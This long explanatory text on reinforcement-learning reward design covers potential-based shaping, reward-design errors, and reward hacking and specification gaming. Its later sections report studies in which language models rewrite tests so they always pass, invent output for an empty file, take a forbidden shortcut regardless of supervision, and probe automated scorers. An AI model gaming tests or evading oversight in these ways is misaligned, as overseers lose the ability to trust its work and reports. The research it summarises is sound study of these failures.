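The potential adds 24 to both complete walks, so the straight one still scores 2 more. Under the simple bonus, the walk with a mistake scores higher.

The proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode. For three steps, with discounting, they are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

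The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general result for an episode of N steps, where G is the original return and G′ the return with shaping:

G′ = G + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot change the potential of the state it starts from, so if the potential at the end is 0, shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. The same argument works from any later state. Klassen notes that it also holds for suboptimal policies, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is nearly optimal without it.

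The discount factor in the formula matters because an agent that discounts gives a later loss less weight than an equal earlier gain. If γ is 0.9 and the designer leaves it out of F, a step forward adds a bonus of 3 now, but a step back on the next move subtracts only 2.7 after discounting.

With the correct formula, the agent can still receive extra reward for doing nothing useful. At γ = 0.9, a robot that stands still at the start collects 0.9 × (−24) + 24 = 2.4 on every step, for a discounted total of 24 if it never moves. A robot that walks to the prize also collects 24 in extra reward, so the extra reward gives no advantage to standing still.

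Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. Such a change may still be harmless in a particular case. With the bonus of 3 and γ at 0.9, walking straight to the prize is worth about 16 and pacing for ever about 6, so the robot finishes. With γ at 0.99, the straight walk is worth about 25 and pacing about 51, so the robot keeps pacing. A designer who tested the bonus only at 0.9 would miss this problem.

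### Where the guarantee stops

Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical theorem assumes the potential stays the same throughout training. The theorem also requires the potential to depend only on the state. If γ is 1, every policy must eventually end the episode. If the task never ends, γ must be below 1 and the potential must be bounded, so that the final term shrinks to zero, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains.

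The potential at the end of an episode is the easiest part for designers to overlook. Grześ gives an example with two exits. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for the first exit and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the agent chooses the exit whose original reward is 0 whenever γ is above about 0.1. Setting the potential to 0 at both exits fixes this.

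The same rule applies when a training program stops an episode at a time limit. The state where the episode stops must have a potential of 0 on that occasion, but it can keep its usual potential in other episodes.

This rule has a drawback when the only reward in a task comes at the goal. Every failed episode from the same start then has the same shaped return, −Φ(s₀), no matter how close the agent came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps the final potentials, giving up the guarantee in exchange for a stronger effect on learning speed.

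Other researchers have tried to extend the guarantee to more kinds of advice. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that a potential may change over time without altering the best policy. A 2015 method converted any Markov bonus into a potential that also depended on the action, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this conversion could change the best policy. They proposed shrinking the bonus to zero by the end of training.

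### What the learner gains from a potential

If shaping does not change the best policy, its benefit must come from how the agent learns that policy. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for agents that learn a value for each action in each state, shaping with a potential has the same effect as starting the values at that potential.

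The robot's first step forward shows why. With shaping and all values starting at 0, the reward is −1 + 3 = 2, so the prediction error is 2. Without shaping, but with values starting at −24 in the first cell and −21 in the next, the prediction error is −1 + (−21) − (−24) = 2. Wiewiora shows that the two learners continue to make identical corrections if they have the same experiences. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, provided their choices depend only on the differences between the values in a state, as they do in most common methods.

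A potential is therefore in effect a first guess about how good each state is, and a poor guess can slow the agent's learning. Wiewiora warns that starting values below the true ones can make the search for a goal extremely long. In a small environment, the designer can set the starting values directly, without shaping. A large neural network has no separate entry for each state, so shaping may still be useful there.

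If a policy-gradient learner waits for the whole return and the potential is 0 at the end of the episode, shaping changes the return from state s onwards from G to G − Φ(s). The potential then acts as a baseline, so it can reduce the noise in the updates but cannot guide the agent towards a goal it has never reached.

The ideal potential is the true value of each state, with 0 at the prize. In the corridor, every correct step then earns 0 and every step back earns −2, so the robot learns of each mistake at once. A designer who knew these values would not need to train the robot, but a rough estimate can help. In a grid where moves succeeded 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated the number of steps remaining as the distance divided by 0.8. They used the negative of this estimate as the potential, then tried half that value, and both sped up learning.

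Training a language model involves the same choice between a late reward and frequent guidance. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) distinguish a reward for the finished answer from rewards for each step of reasoning. Step rewards give the model more to learn from, but the model can also collect them without making progress, as the bicycle did by riding in circles. Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that a model could earn high step rewards by repeating correct but unnecessary steps. One of their remedies was to reward the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, which limits the total reward much as a potential does.

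### The best reward for a limited agent

Ng and colleagues asked which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto instead separated the designer's measure of success from the reward the agent learns from. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward that leads to the highest expected success by the designer's measure, given how the agent learns and how much time it has. They based this on evolution, which selects for reproduction, while animals learn from hunger and pain.

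Their test environment was a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and success is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. Thirst doesn't count towards success, but the best reward they found gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't, which encouraged drinking as a step towards eating.

The added potential helps an agent with limited foresight, such as a corridor robot that compares only the rewards for its next step. The original reward gives this robot no reason to go forward until it stands beside the prize. With the potential from the table, it compares +2 with −4 and walks straight to the prize. The best policy is the same under both rewards, but this robot can find it only with the potential added. An agent with unlimited foresight would not need the potential, because it could do no better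 than to maximise the designer's own measure.

### Trial and error

The best reward may therefore depend on the agent as well as the task. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how strong this dependence is. They also surveyed 24 experts, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward by adjusting it by hand until training worked.

They used the food-and-water grid with 200-step episodes. Each reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. After excluding some that obviously failed to express the task, they trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the total time agents spent not hungry during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the functions again.

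The rankings were barely correlated. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the correlation was 0.07 when the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when the learning rate changed. Across four learning algorithms and 107 reward functions, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With the same reward function, the agent averaged 232,055 steps without hunger over a training run using one algorithm and 107 using another.

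Some of the differences in average score among the thousands of rewards may be noise, since each average came from only ten training runs. Booth and colleagues therefore repeated selected comparisons up to 1,000 times, and large differences remained. The scores also counted every episode from the start of training, so they measured speed of learning as well as the final result. For two of the four algorithms, the best reward simply gave 1 when the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise.

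The researchers then gave 30 people an hour to train the best agent they could. The participants, mostly doctoral students, had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. They could choose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. The plain reward would have worked with any of the algorithms on offer, but 97% of the participants added guidance.

Just over half of the participants (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. Most had ranked the four conditions by how good each seemed and assigned numbers to match. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, because a hungry agent there earns 0.3 on most steps, but if it goes to the food, it risks becoming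 thirsty far from the water. Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards add up over time.

Participants also tuned their rewards to one set-up. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in easy layouts, 15 had earlier discarded a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. These results come from a single small task, and participants had an hour, which is less than a real project allows. The errors are still striking, because choosing four numbers for a grid is among the easiest reward design problems.

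Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, show how little it helps to get the order right. In a small grid with lava and a goal, they drew 1,000 random rewards in which lava was worst, ordinary ground came next and the goal was best. For 90.5% of these rewards, the best policy was one that another policy could beat, by reaching the goal sooner or avoiding lava longer without doing worse on the other count. They prove that a designer can avoid this by making lava worse than wandering on ordinary ground for ever, and the goal better:

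r(lava) < r(ground) / (1 − γ) < r(goal)

With γ at 0.9 and a reward of −0.1 for ordinary ground, the middle term is −1. The reward for lava must then be below −1 and the reward for the goal above −1. The rule applies when both lava and the goal end the episode.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers can also accept that the reward they write will be wrong somewhere. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence about the one its designer intended. The agent assumes that the designer chose a reward that worked well in the environments the designer had in mind. For each reward the designer might have intended, it estimates

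P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × score)

The score is how much intended reward the agent earns in the training environment when it behaves as the written reward leads it to. A larger β means a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intended reward.

In an example from "Inverse Reward Design", a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to lava being harmless and to lava carrying a penalty of 100. No training map contained lava, so the written reward would have worked equally well in training either way, and the two possibilities remain equally likely. If crossing the lava saves three steps with a penalty of 1 each, the expected penalty of 50 far outweighs the saving. The robot in the paper is even more cautious and plans for the worst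 of the rewards it considers plausible.

Booth and colleagues found evidence for the assumption that designers write rewards that suit the cases they picture. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 submitted rewards worked, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. However, a robot that relies on this assumption can be cautious about lava only if lava is among the features it considers, and a robot that treats everything unfamiliar as a possible disaster may be of little use. Another approach leaves the correction to the designer. A tool that He and Dragan built in 2021 searches for environments where a written reward leads to bad behaviour and shows them to the designer.

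### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of the trial and error in reward design. Eureka, a system that Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues presented in 2023, gave GPT-4 the code of a simulated environment and a description of the task. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions as code. The system trained an agent on each one and scored the agents with a measure of success supplied by people. It then returned the best reward function to GPT-4, with a record of how the value of each term had changed during training. GPT-4 wrote 16 new versions, and the cycle ran five times.

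Across 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot, Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks. The winning rewards often correlated only weakly with the human ones, especially on the hardest tasks. This fits the idea that many rewards can lead an agent to the same goal. Part of the advantage is that Eureka tried 80 rewards in a run, while the participants in the study by Booth and colleagues tried about four each. Eureka also shares their main weakness, which is selecting rewards that work with one algorithm and one group of settings.

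*Text2Reward*, also from 2023, produced rewards that matched or beat expert ones on 13 of 17 robot manipulation tasks. *DrEureka*, a 2024 successor to Eureka, wrote rewards for real robots and trained a four-legged one to balance on a yoga ball. Its instructions to the language model explicitly required safe behaviour, which a measure of success such as speed leaves out. In *R\** (2025), a language model proposed the terms of the reward and a separate procedure adjusted their weights.

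By 2025, researchers were also using machine-written rewards to train language models. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues had a model write a checklist for each question in medicine and science. Another model marked answers against the checklist, and the marks became the reward. This extends reinforcement learning to questions whose answers a program can't check. Pan and colleagues note that AI judges are cheaper than human ones, but warn that they tend to favour their own writing and can be swayed by the order of the answers.

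Bahrpeyma lists guidance from language models as one of twelve families of adaptive reward, and considers how to balance fast changes to the reward with stable learning an open problem. The theorem of Ng and colleagues does not apply to a system like Eureka, which replaces the whole reward instead of adding a potential-based term to it. A designer who already has a trustworthy but sparse reward could ask the language model for a potential instead. A bad potential might slow the agent's learning, but it would not change the best policy.

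## When the agent optimises something the designer did not intend

Shaping with a potential preserves the behaviour that is optimal under the designer's reward, even if that reward is wrong. In most projects, the reward is only a stand-in for what the designer wants. An owner who wants a tidy room can't write "tidy" as a line of code, so she gives a cleaning robot a reward of 1 for every toy it drops into a box. The toy count is a proxy reward, whereas the true reward would measure the tidiness she cares about.

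Suppose a robot earns one point each time it puts a toy in a box, and five toys lie on the floor. Putting them all away earns 5 points and leaves the floor clear. If the robot then tips the box out and puts three toys back before time runs out, it earns 8 points but leaves two toys on the floor. If the robot happens to do this during training, the learning algorithm makes it more likely to do it again. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

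### An exact definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea precise. Write J₁(π) for the expected true return of a policy π, and J₂(π) for its expected proxy return. The two rewards are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there is a pair of policies, π and π′, where moving from π′ to π raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. The definition leaves out how the agent learns, because nobody can reliably predict which policies training will pass through.

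Their example is a robot that chooses which rooms to clean in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because switching from one choice of rooms to another never raises the proxy reward while lowering the value to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot gets more reward for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the latter.

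Rounding can cause the same trouble. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy of 1 per room is safe because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, it is worth more than the other two rooms together, but the proxy still gives 2 for those and 1 for the kitchen.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

In this house, the proxy that ignores the kitchen is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. Its expected return is 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward. If it switches to always cleaning the attic and never the kitchen, the proxy return rises to 1 and the true return falls to 1.

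Skalse and colleagues prove that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable over all stochastic policies only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A reward that gives every policy the same return is useless for training.

The proof is short for an agent that can choose at random between complete plans at the start of an episode. Suppose a true reward and a proxy are unhackable, neither is constant, and they share a best plan and a worst plan. Lotteries between these two plans form a scale from 0 to 1, given by the probability of choosing the best plan. Any other policy has the same true return as some lottery on this scale and the same proxy return as some lottery, possibly a different one. If those lotteries were at 0.4 and 0.6, the lottery at 0.5 would have a higher true return than the policy and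 a lower proxy return, so the rewards would be hackable. The two points must therefore be the same for every policy, which means that the rewards rank all policies alike.

Ordinary policies choose step by step and can't draw lots in this way, but the theorem still covers them. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as the weights. Some small adjustment to the policy raises its return under one reward and lowers it under the other, unless the true reward and the proxy weight these frequencies in the same proportions, ignoring differences that affect all policies equally. This holds even among policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, because small adjustments are still possible among them.

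When the list of policies is finite, a proxy can differ from the true reward and still be useful and unhackable. Skalse and colleagues stated this for any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition, which they had missed, that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. The condition is needed because, with only two policies, a proxy can only rank them in the right order, in the wrong order or as equal, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, hackable or useless.

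The theorem proves that harmful changes of policy exist, but not that training will find them. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also includes cases no designer would worry about. For example, a dishwashing robot could in principle abandon the dishes and solve climate change, which would lower its proxy return and raise the true one, but it won't find that policy while learning to wash plates.

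A looser definition compares the agent with a base policy, such as typical human driving. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The robot that tips out the toy box ends with three toys put away. That counts as hacking if the base policy usually puts away four, but not if it usually puts away two, even though a robot that put everything away would do better. This definition suits engineers, who usually start with a system that behaves tolerably and don't want training to make it worse.

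### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correctly specified reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still crossed the level skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

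Going right and getting the coin had earned exactly the same reward in every training level, so the reward gave the agent no reason to learn one rather than the other. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent acts competently in new surroundings but earns little reward there and appears to pursue some other goal. Unlike the toy-box robot, whose designer could see its reward rise as it misbehaved, the CoinRun agent earns less reward when it misbehaves, so anyone who tests it in a level where going right does not lead to the coin can detect the mistake from its low reward.

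The learned goal can be hard to predict. Agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When it was later given twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

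The remedy is to vary the training cases. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But this works only if the designer has noticed which two goals can't be told apart in the training cases.

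### Larger agents and sudden shifts

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether more capable agents do more reward hacking. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained agents on the proxies and scored the agents by the true reward. Five proxies led to a fall in true reward, and four of these falls came abruptly as the agent's network grew.

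In one traffic task, the true reward was higher for shorter journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks let their cars join the motorway, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks parked the cars on the slip road, which kept the average speed higher. If 19 cars pass at 100 km/h while one stands still, the average is 95 km/h, but if all 20 travel at 90 km/h to let the last one in, the average is 90. High average speed goes with short journeys as long as every car keeps moving, so a designer who checked the proxy on the small networks would have found nothing wrong.

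Greater capability did not always lead to worse results. In one version of *Riverraid*, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks also earned higher scores in the game itself. The agents were small by today's standards and the researchers had deliberately built in the flaws, so these results show how hacking can grow with capability but give little evidence of how often it does.

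### Quality that rises and then falls

Language models often learn from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised too far against such a model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores, which they called "gold", as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised language models against the smaller ones.

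They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then declined while the proxy score kept climbing. The formulas that fitted the gold score were

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

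Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the original ones. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so one can calculate the gold score for any n. With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the gold score is 0.83 for the best of 10 answers, peaks at 1.00 for the best of 147, and falls to 0.75 for the best of 22,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its prediction at n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to the data they used to choose it.

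Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in true quality. If the proxy were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same spread as the true score, true quality would keep rising, half as fast as the proxy. A decline requires a different kind of error, such as mistakes in scoring answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion, which appears to conflict with the traffic result. But Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and the amount of optimisation may matter more here than model size.

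The same curve appears when engineers train on people's preferences directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits this case, and that correcting for the model's tendency to write longer answers does not prevent the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines a gap in the original study, which varied the amount of preference data but found no clear law for its effect. Designers still have no accurate law for predicting how far a model can safely move for a given number of human judgements.

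### How often current models do it

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish four ways language models exploit loopholes in their rewards: using surface features such as length or flattery, fabricating reasoning that ends in an acceptable answer, manipulating the judge's biases, and tampering with the tests or logs.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) measured how readily finished models game their tasks in eight settings. In one, the model must summarise several articles, but one file is empty and the scoring program checks only the format. The model games the task if it invents a summary for the empty file. In another, a customer-service model must send every customer a link for rating it, and it games the task if it omits the link more often for angry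 customers. All the leading models gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least. The ranking is of little use now because these models date from 2025 and their makers have since replaced them, but the comparisons between training methods should stay useful for longer.

The clearest of these examples involves reinforcement learning for reasoning. In each of four pairs of open models, developers had used this training to produce the second model from the first. The second model gamed its tasks more often, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. The increase averaged 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere, which is consistent with the training's heavy reliance on code and mathematics. Part of the increase may be due to greater competence, since some of the original models couldn't get far enough in the harder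 tasks to game them.

More reasoning at the time of use had a weaker effect. All six models gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error, and every model had at least one setting where it gamed less at high effort. Telling the models to skip a task they couldn't solve cut the rate of invented summaries below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. Naming the exploit and forbidding it also reduced gaming for nearly all models, though the reduction was much smaller in the coding tasks, and a company that deploys a model would rarely know every exploit to forbid.

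In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and colleagues studied how models learn to cheat. They gave each model two files it could edit, one with an arithmetic puzzle and one with the test that checks the answer. The proxy reward was 1 if the test passed. The researchers also checked the arithmetic themselves to get an exact true reward, which they did not use in training. Of eight ordinary models trained this way, only two learned to cheat.

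The result changed when the models were trained, before reinforcement learning, on about 15,600 worked solutions by a stronger model, o4-mini. The researchers had kept every solution that passed the test, including the 1.2% that passed by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not cheated under reinforcement learning alone, now cheated on 96% of problems, mostly by rewriting the test so that it always passed. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the same examples and still did not cheat. The few bad examples seem to introduce the cheating, which reinforcement learning then strengthens. The cheating also carried over to ordinary programming tasks, and the section on character discusses this kind of spread.

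*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) presents a text version of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a well-known set of small test worlds from 2017. Each relevant world has an observed reward, which the agent sees, and a hidden reward, which reflects what the designer wanted. In a world with a forbidden shortcut and a supervisor who is sometimes absent, all four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 in observed reward and 13.4 in hidden reward.

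In the Boat Race world, the agent is meant to travel round a circuit and earns reward on tiles marked with arrows. GPT-5-mini instead stepped on and off a single tile, much as the bicycle agent rode in circles. It earned a hidden reward of 12.7, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, earned 48.4. GPT-5-mini also earned less *observed* reward (9.4 against 24.1), so its behaviour looks more like getting stuck than like a successful hack.

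Some of the gap between the two rewards arose because the models weren't told the aim of each world. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still less than half of what the Thinking model achieved without being told. A model could also earn a high hidden reward by accident. In a world that tests whether an agent accepts being switched off, the Thinking model scored well because it mistook the off-switch tile for an object to collect.

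Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. The gap between observed and hidden reward widened. They attribute this to the models' early competence, which lets the models settle on a rewarding habit before trying the safer route. Changing the prompt, choosing actions more randomly and giving finer credit for individual steps did not solve the problem.

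Agents have also shown interest in the scoring itself outside such experiments. OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how an automated scorer worked.

### Better tests

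When an agent exploits a gap between the proxy and the aim, the natural response is to narrow the gap, which for software means writing better tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small data parser to a whole operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but a smaller share of the hidden ones, and the difference was larger for smaller models.

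The direction is the opposite of what the traffic experiment would suggest. One reason may be that this gap mixes two failures. Some agents game a particular test by writing code just to satisfy it, while others lack the skill to make two features work together, which will be more common among weaker models. Hidden tests catch both kinds of faulty work where visible tests miss them, but they lose this advantage once training rewards passing them. They then become part of the proxy, and the designer needs new ones.

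### Several proxies and limits on optimisation

Designers can also combine several reward models, hoping that when one overrates a bad answer, the others won't. Suppose each of three models overrates a certain kind of bad answer 10% of the time, and the designer uses the lowest of the three scores. That score is too high only when all three models overrate the answer, which happens for one in 1,000 such answers if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they always make the same errors.

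Real reward models fall between these cases. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that groups of reward models reduced over-optimisation. Groups whose members had separate pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns from general text, did better than groups whose members differed only in later fine-tuning. Some hacks still worked against every group because all its members shared the same error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews this evidence and adds that combining the scores cautiously helps most when the human labels are noisy. Extra reward models are therefore worth having if they make different errors, which is less likely when they are all trained on the same preference data.

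Another approach is to keep the flawed proxy but limit how hard the agent pursues it. Most training from human feedback keeps the model near its starting point by subtracting a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty worked like stopping early. The model ended at a lower divergence, but its gold score was no higher than an unpenalised model's at the same divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. The researchers could see where to stop because they had a gold score, but a designer with only the proxy cannot, because the proxy score keeps improving after the gold score peaks.

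People's judgements can supply some of the missing information. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes correcting a proxy with feedback and proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for the corrected reward does no worse than the reference policy under the true reward. This rules out hacking in the looser sense of *Correlated Proxies*, but the resulting policy can still be poor if the reference policy is poor.

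### Penalties for known exploits

A designer who recognises an exploit can penalise it. Khalifa and colleagues tried such penalties, among other remedies, on their cheating models. The designer must first know which solutions are cheats. That check is exact and easy in an arithmetic puzzle, but in most real projects, being able to do it would amount to already having the true reward.

Designers usually have only an imperfect detector of reward hacking. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) report reducing reward hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled tests across games and simulated robots. They found the trade-offs harder to manage in practice because detectors raise false alarms and agents adapt to them.

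A simple calculation shows both problems. Suppose an agent solves 20% of its problems honestly, for an average reward of 0.2, and can cheat to pass every test. Cheating earns 1 if the detector misses it and −1 if the detector catches it. If the detector catches a third of the cheats, cheating earns 0.33 on average, which is still more than honest attempts earn, and training reinforces the cheats the detector misses. Raising the penalty to 10 lowers the average reward for cheating to about −2.7. But if the detector also flags 5% of honest attempts, their average reward falls to about −0.3, and an agent that can decline a problem for a reward of 0 does better by declining.

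## When the sign of a reward changes the best behaviour

Ending an episode works like declining a problem, because the agent then receives no more rewards or penalties. An agent penalised at every step has a reason to end the episode early, while one rewarded at every step has a reason to prolong it. But if the task never ends, or the agent can't influence when it ends, the sign of the rewards doesn't change the best behaviour.

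### When only the differences count

Suppose the corridor robot returns to the start each time it reaches the prize, and the task never ends. Each time step gives a reward of −1, reaching the prize adds 10, and the discount factor is 0.99. The discounted return from the start is about 20.6 if the robot always walks straight to the prize, and −100 if it stands still for ever.

The designer now adds 2 to every reward, so an ordinary step earns 1 instead of costing 1. Walking rises to about 220.6 and standing still to 100. Both have gone up by 200, and walking is still better by the same margin. In general, adding a constant c to every reward adds

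c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

to the value of every state under every policy, a sum that *Optimal value function of shifted rewards* (2020) also works out. The ranking of the policies can't change, so the best one stays the best.

Tomasik shows that the same holds for an episode of fixed length. With exactly 20 steps and no discounting, the robot's total is 10 − 20 = −10 if it walks to the prize and waits there, and −20 if it never moves. Adding 2 to every reward raises both totals by 40, to 30 and 20. Walking still earns 10 more than never moving, so the best policy is the same even though the totals are now positive. However, a learner may find that policy sooner with one sign than with the other, which is covered in the next section.

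### A pit beside the start

Now the episode ends at the prize, and there is a pit one step behind the robot's starting cell. Falling into the pit also ends the episode and adds a penalty of 5 to the usual penalty for the step. Without discounting, the robot's two ways of finishing compare as follows.

| Cost of each step | Walk eight steps to the prize | Step into the pit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −5 |
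| 1 | 2 | −6 |
| 2 | −6 | −7 |
| 3 | −14 | −8 |

At a step cost of 3, the best policy is to jump into the pit, because raising the cost from 1 to 3 takes 16 points from the eight-step walk to the prize but only 2 from the one-step fall. With a step cost of k, the walk returns 10 − 8k and the fall returns −5 − k, so the best policy changes when k is about 2.14. A designer who raised the cost above this to make the robot hurry would get a robot that jumps into the pit.

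Testing could easily miss this. With a penalty of 3 per step, a robot that starts six steps from the prize still walks to it, because the pit is now three steps away and the prize makes up for the longer walk. The designer could instead increase the pit's penalty, but the size needed depends on the length of the corridor. With the same step penalty, the pit's penalty must be more than 11 to keep the robot out. If the prize were 16 steps away, the pit's penalty would have to be more than 35.

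A positive reward for each step causes the opposite problem. Suppose each step earns 1, the prize is still 10 and the discount factor is 0.99. Wandering for ever is worth 100 and walking straight to the prize is worth about 17, so the best policy never finishes. A robot that finishes gives up all the later step rewards, which are worth γ/(1 − γ) = 99 at the moment of its last step, so finishing is worthwhile only if the prize is above 99. At a discount factor of 0.9, the robot gives up only 9, and the prize of 10 is enough. With that prize, finishing is no longer the best choice once the discount factor passes about 0.91.

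*RL Solutions Chap3*, a set of answers to textbook exercises, gives noughts and crosses as another example, since an agent that earned a constant reward for every move would rather win late than early. If a win earns 1 and each move earns another 1, a first player who wins on the third move scores 4, but one who draws on the fifth scores 5. The agent would prefer a long draw to a quick win. (A potential-based bonus would avoid this trouble.)

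### Continuing the reward after the end

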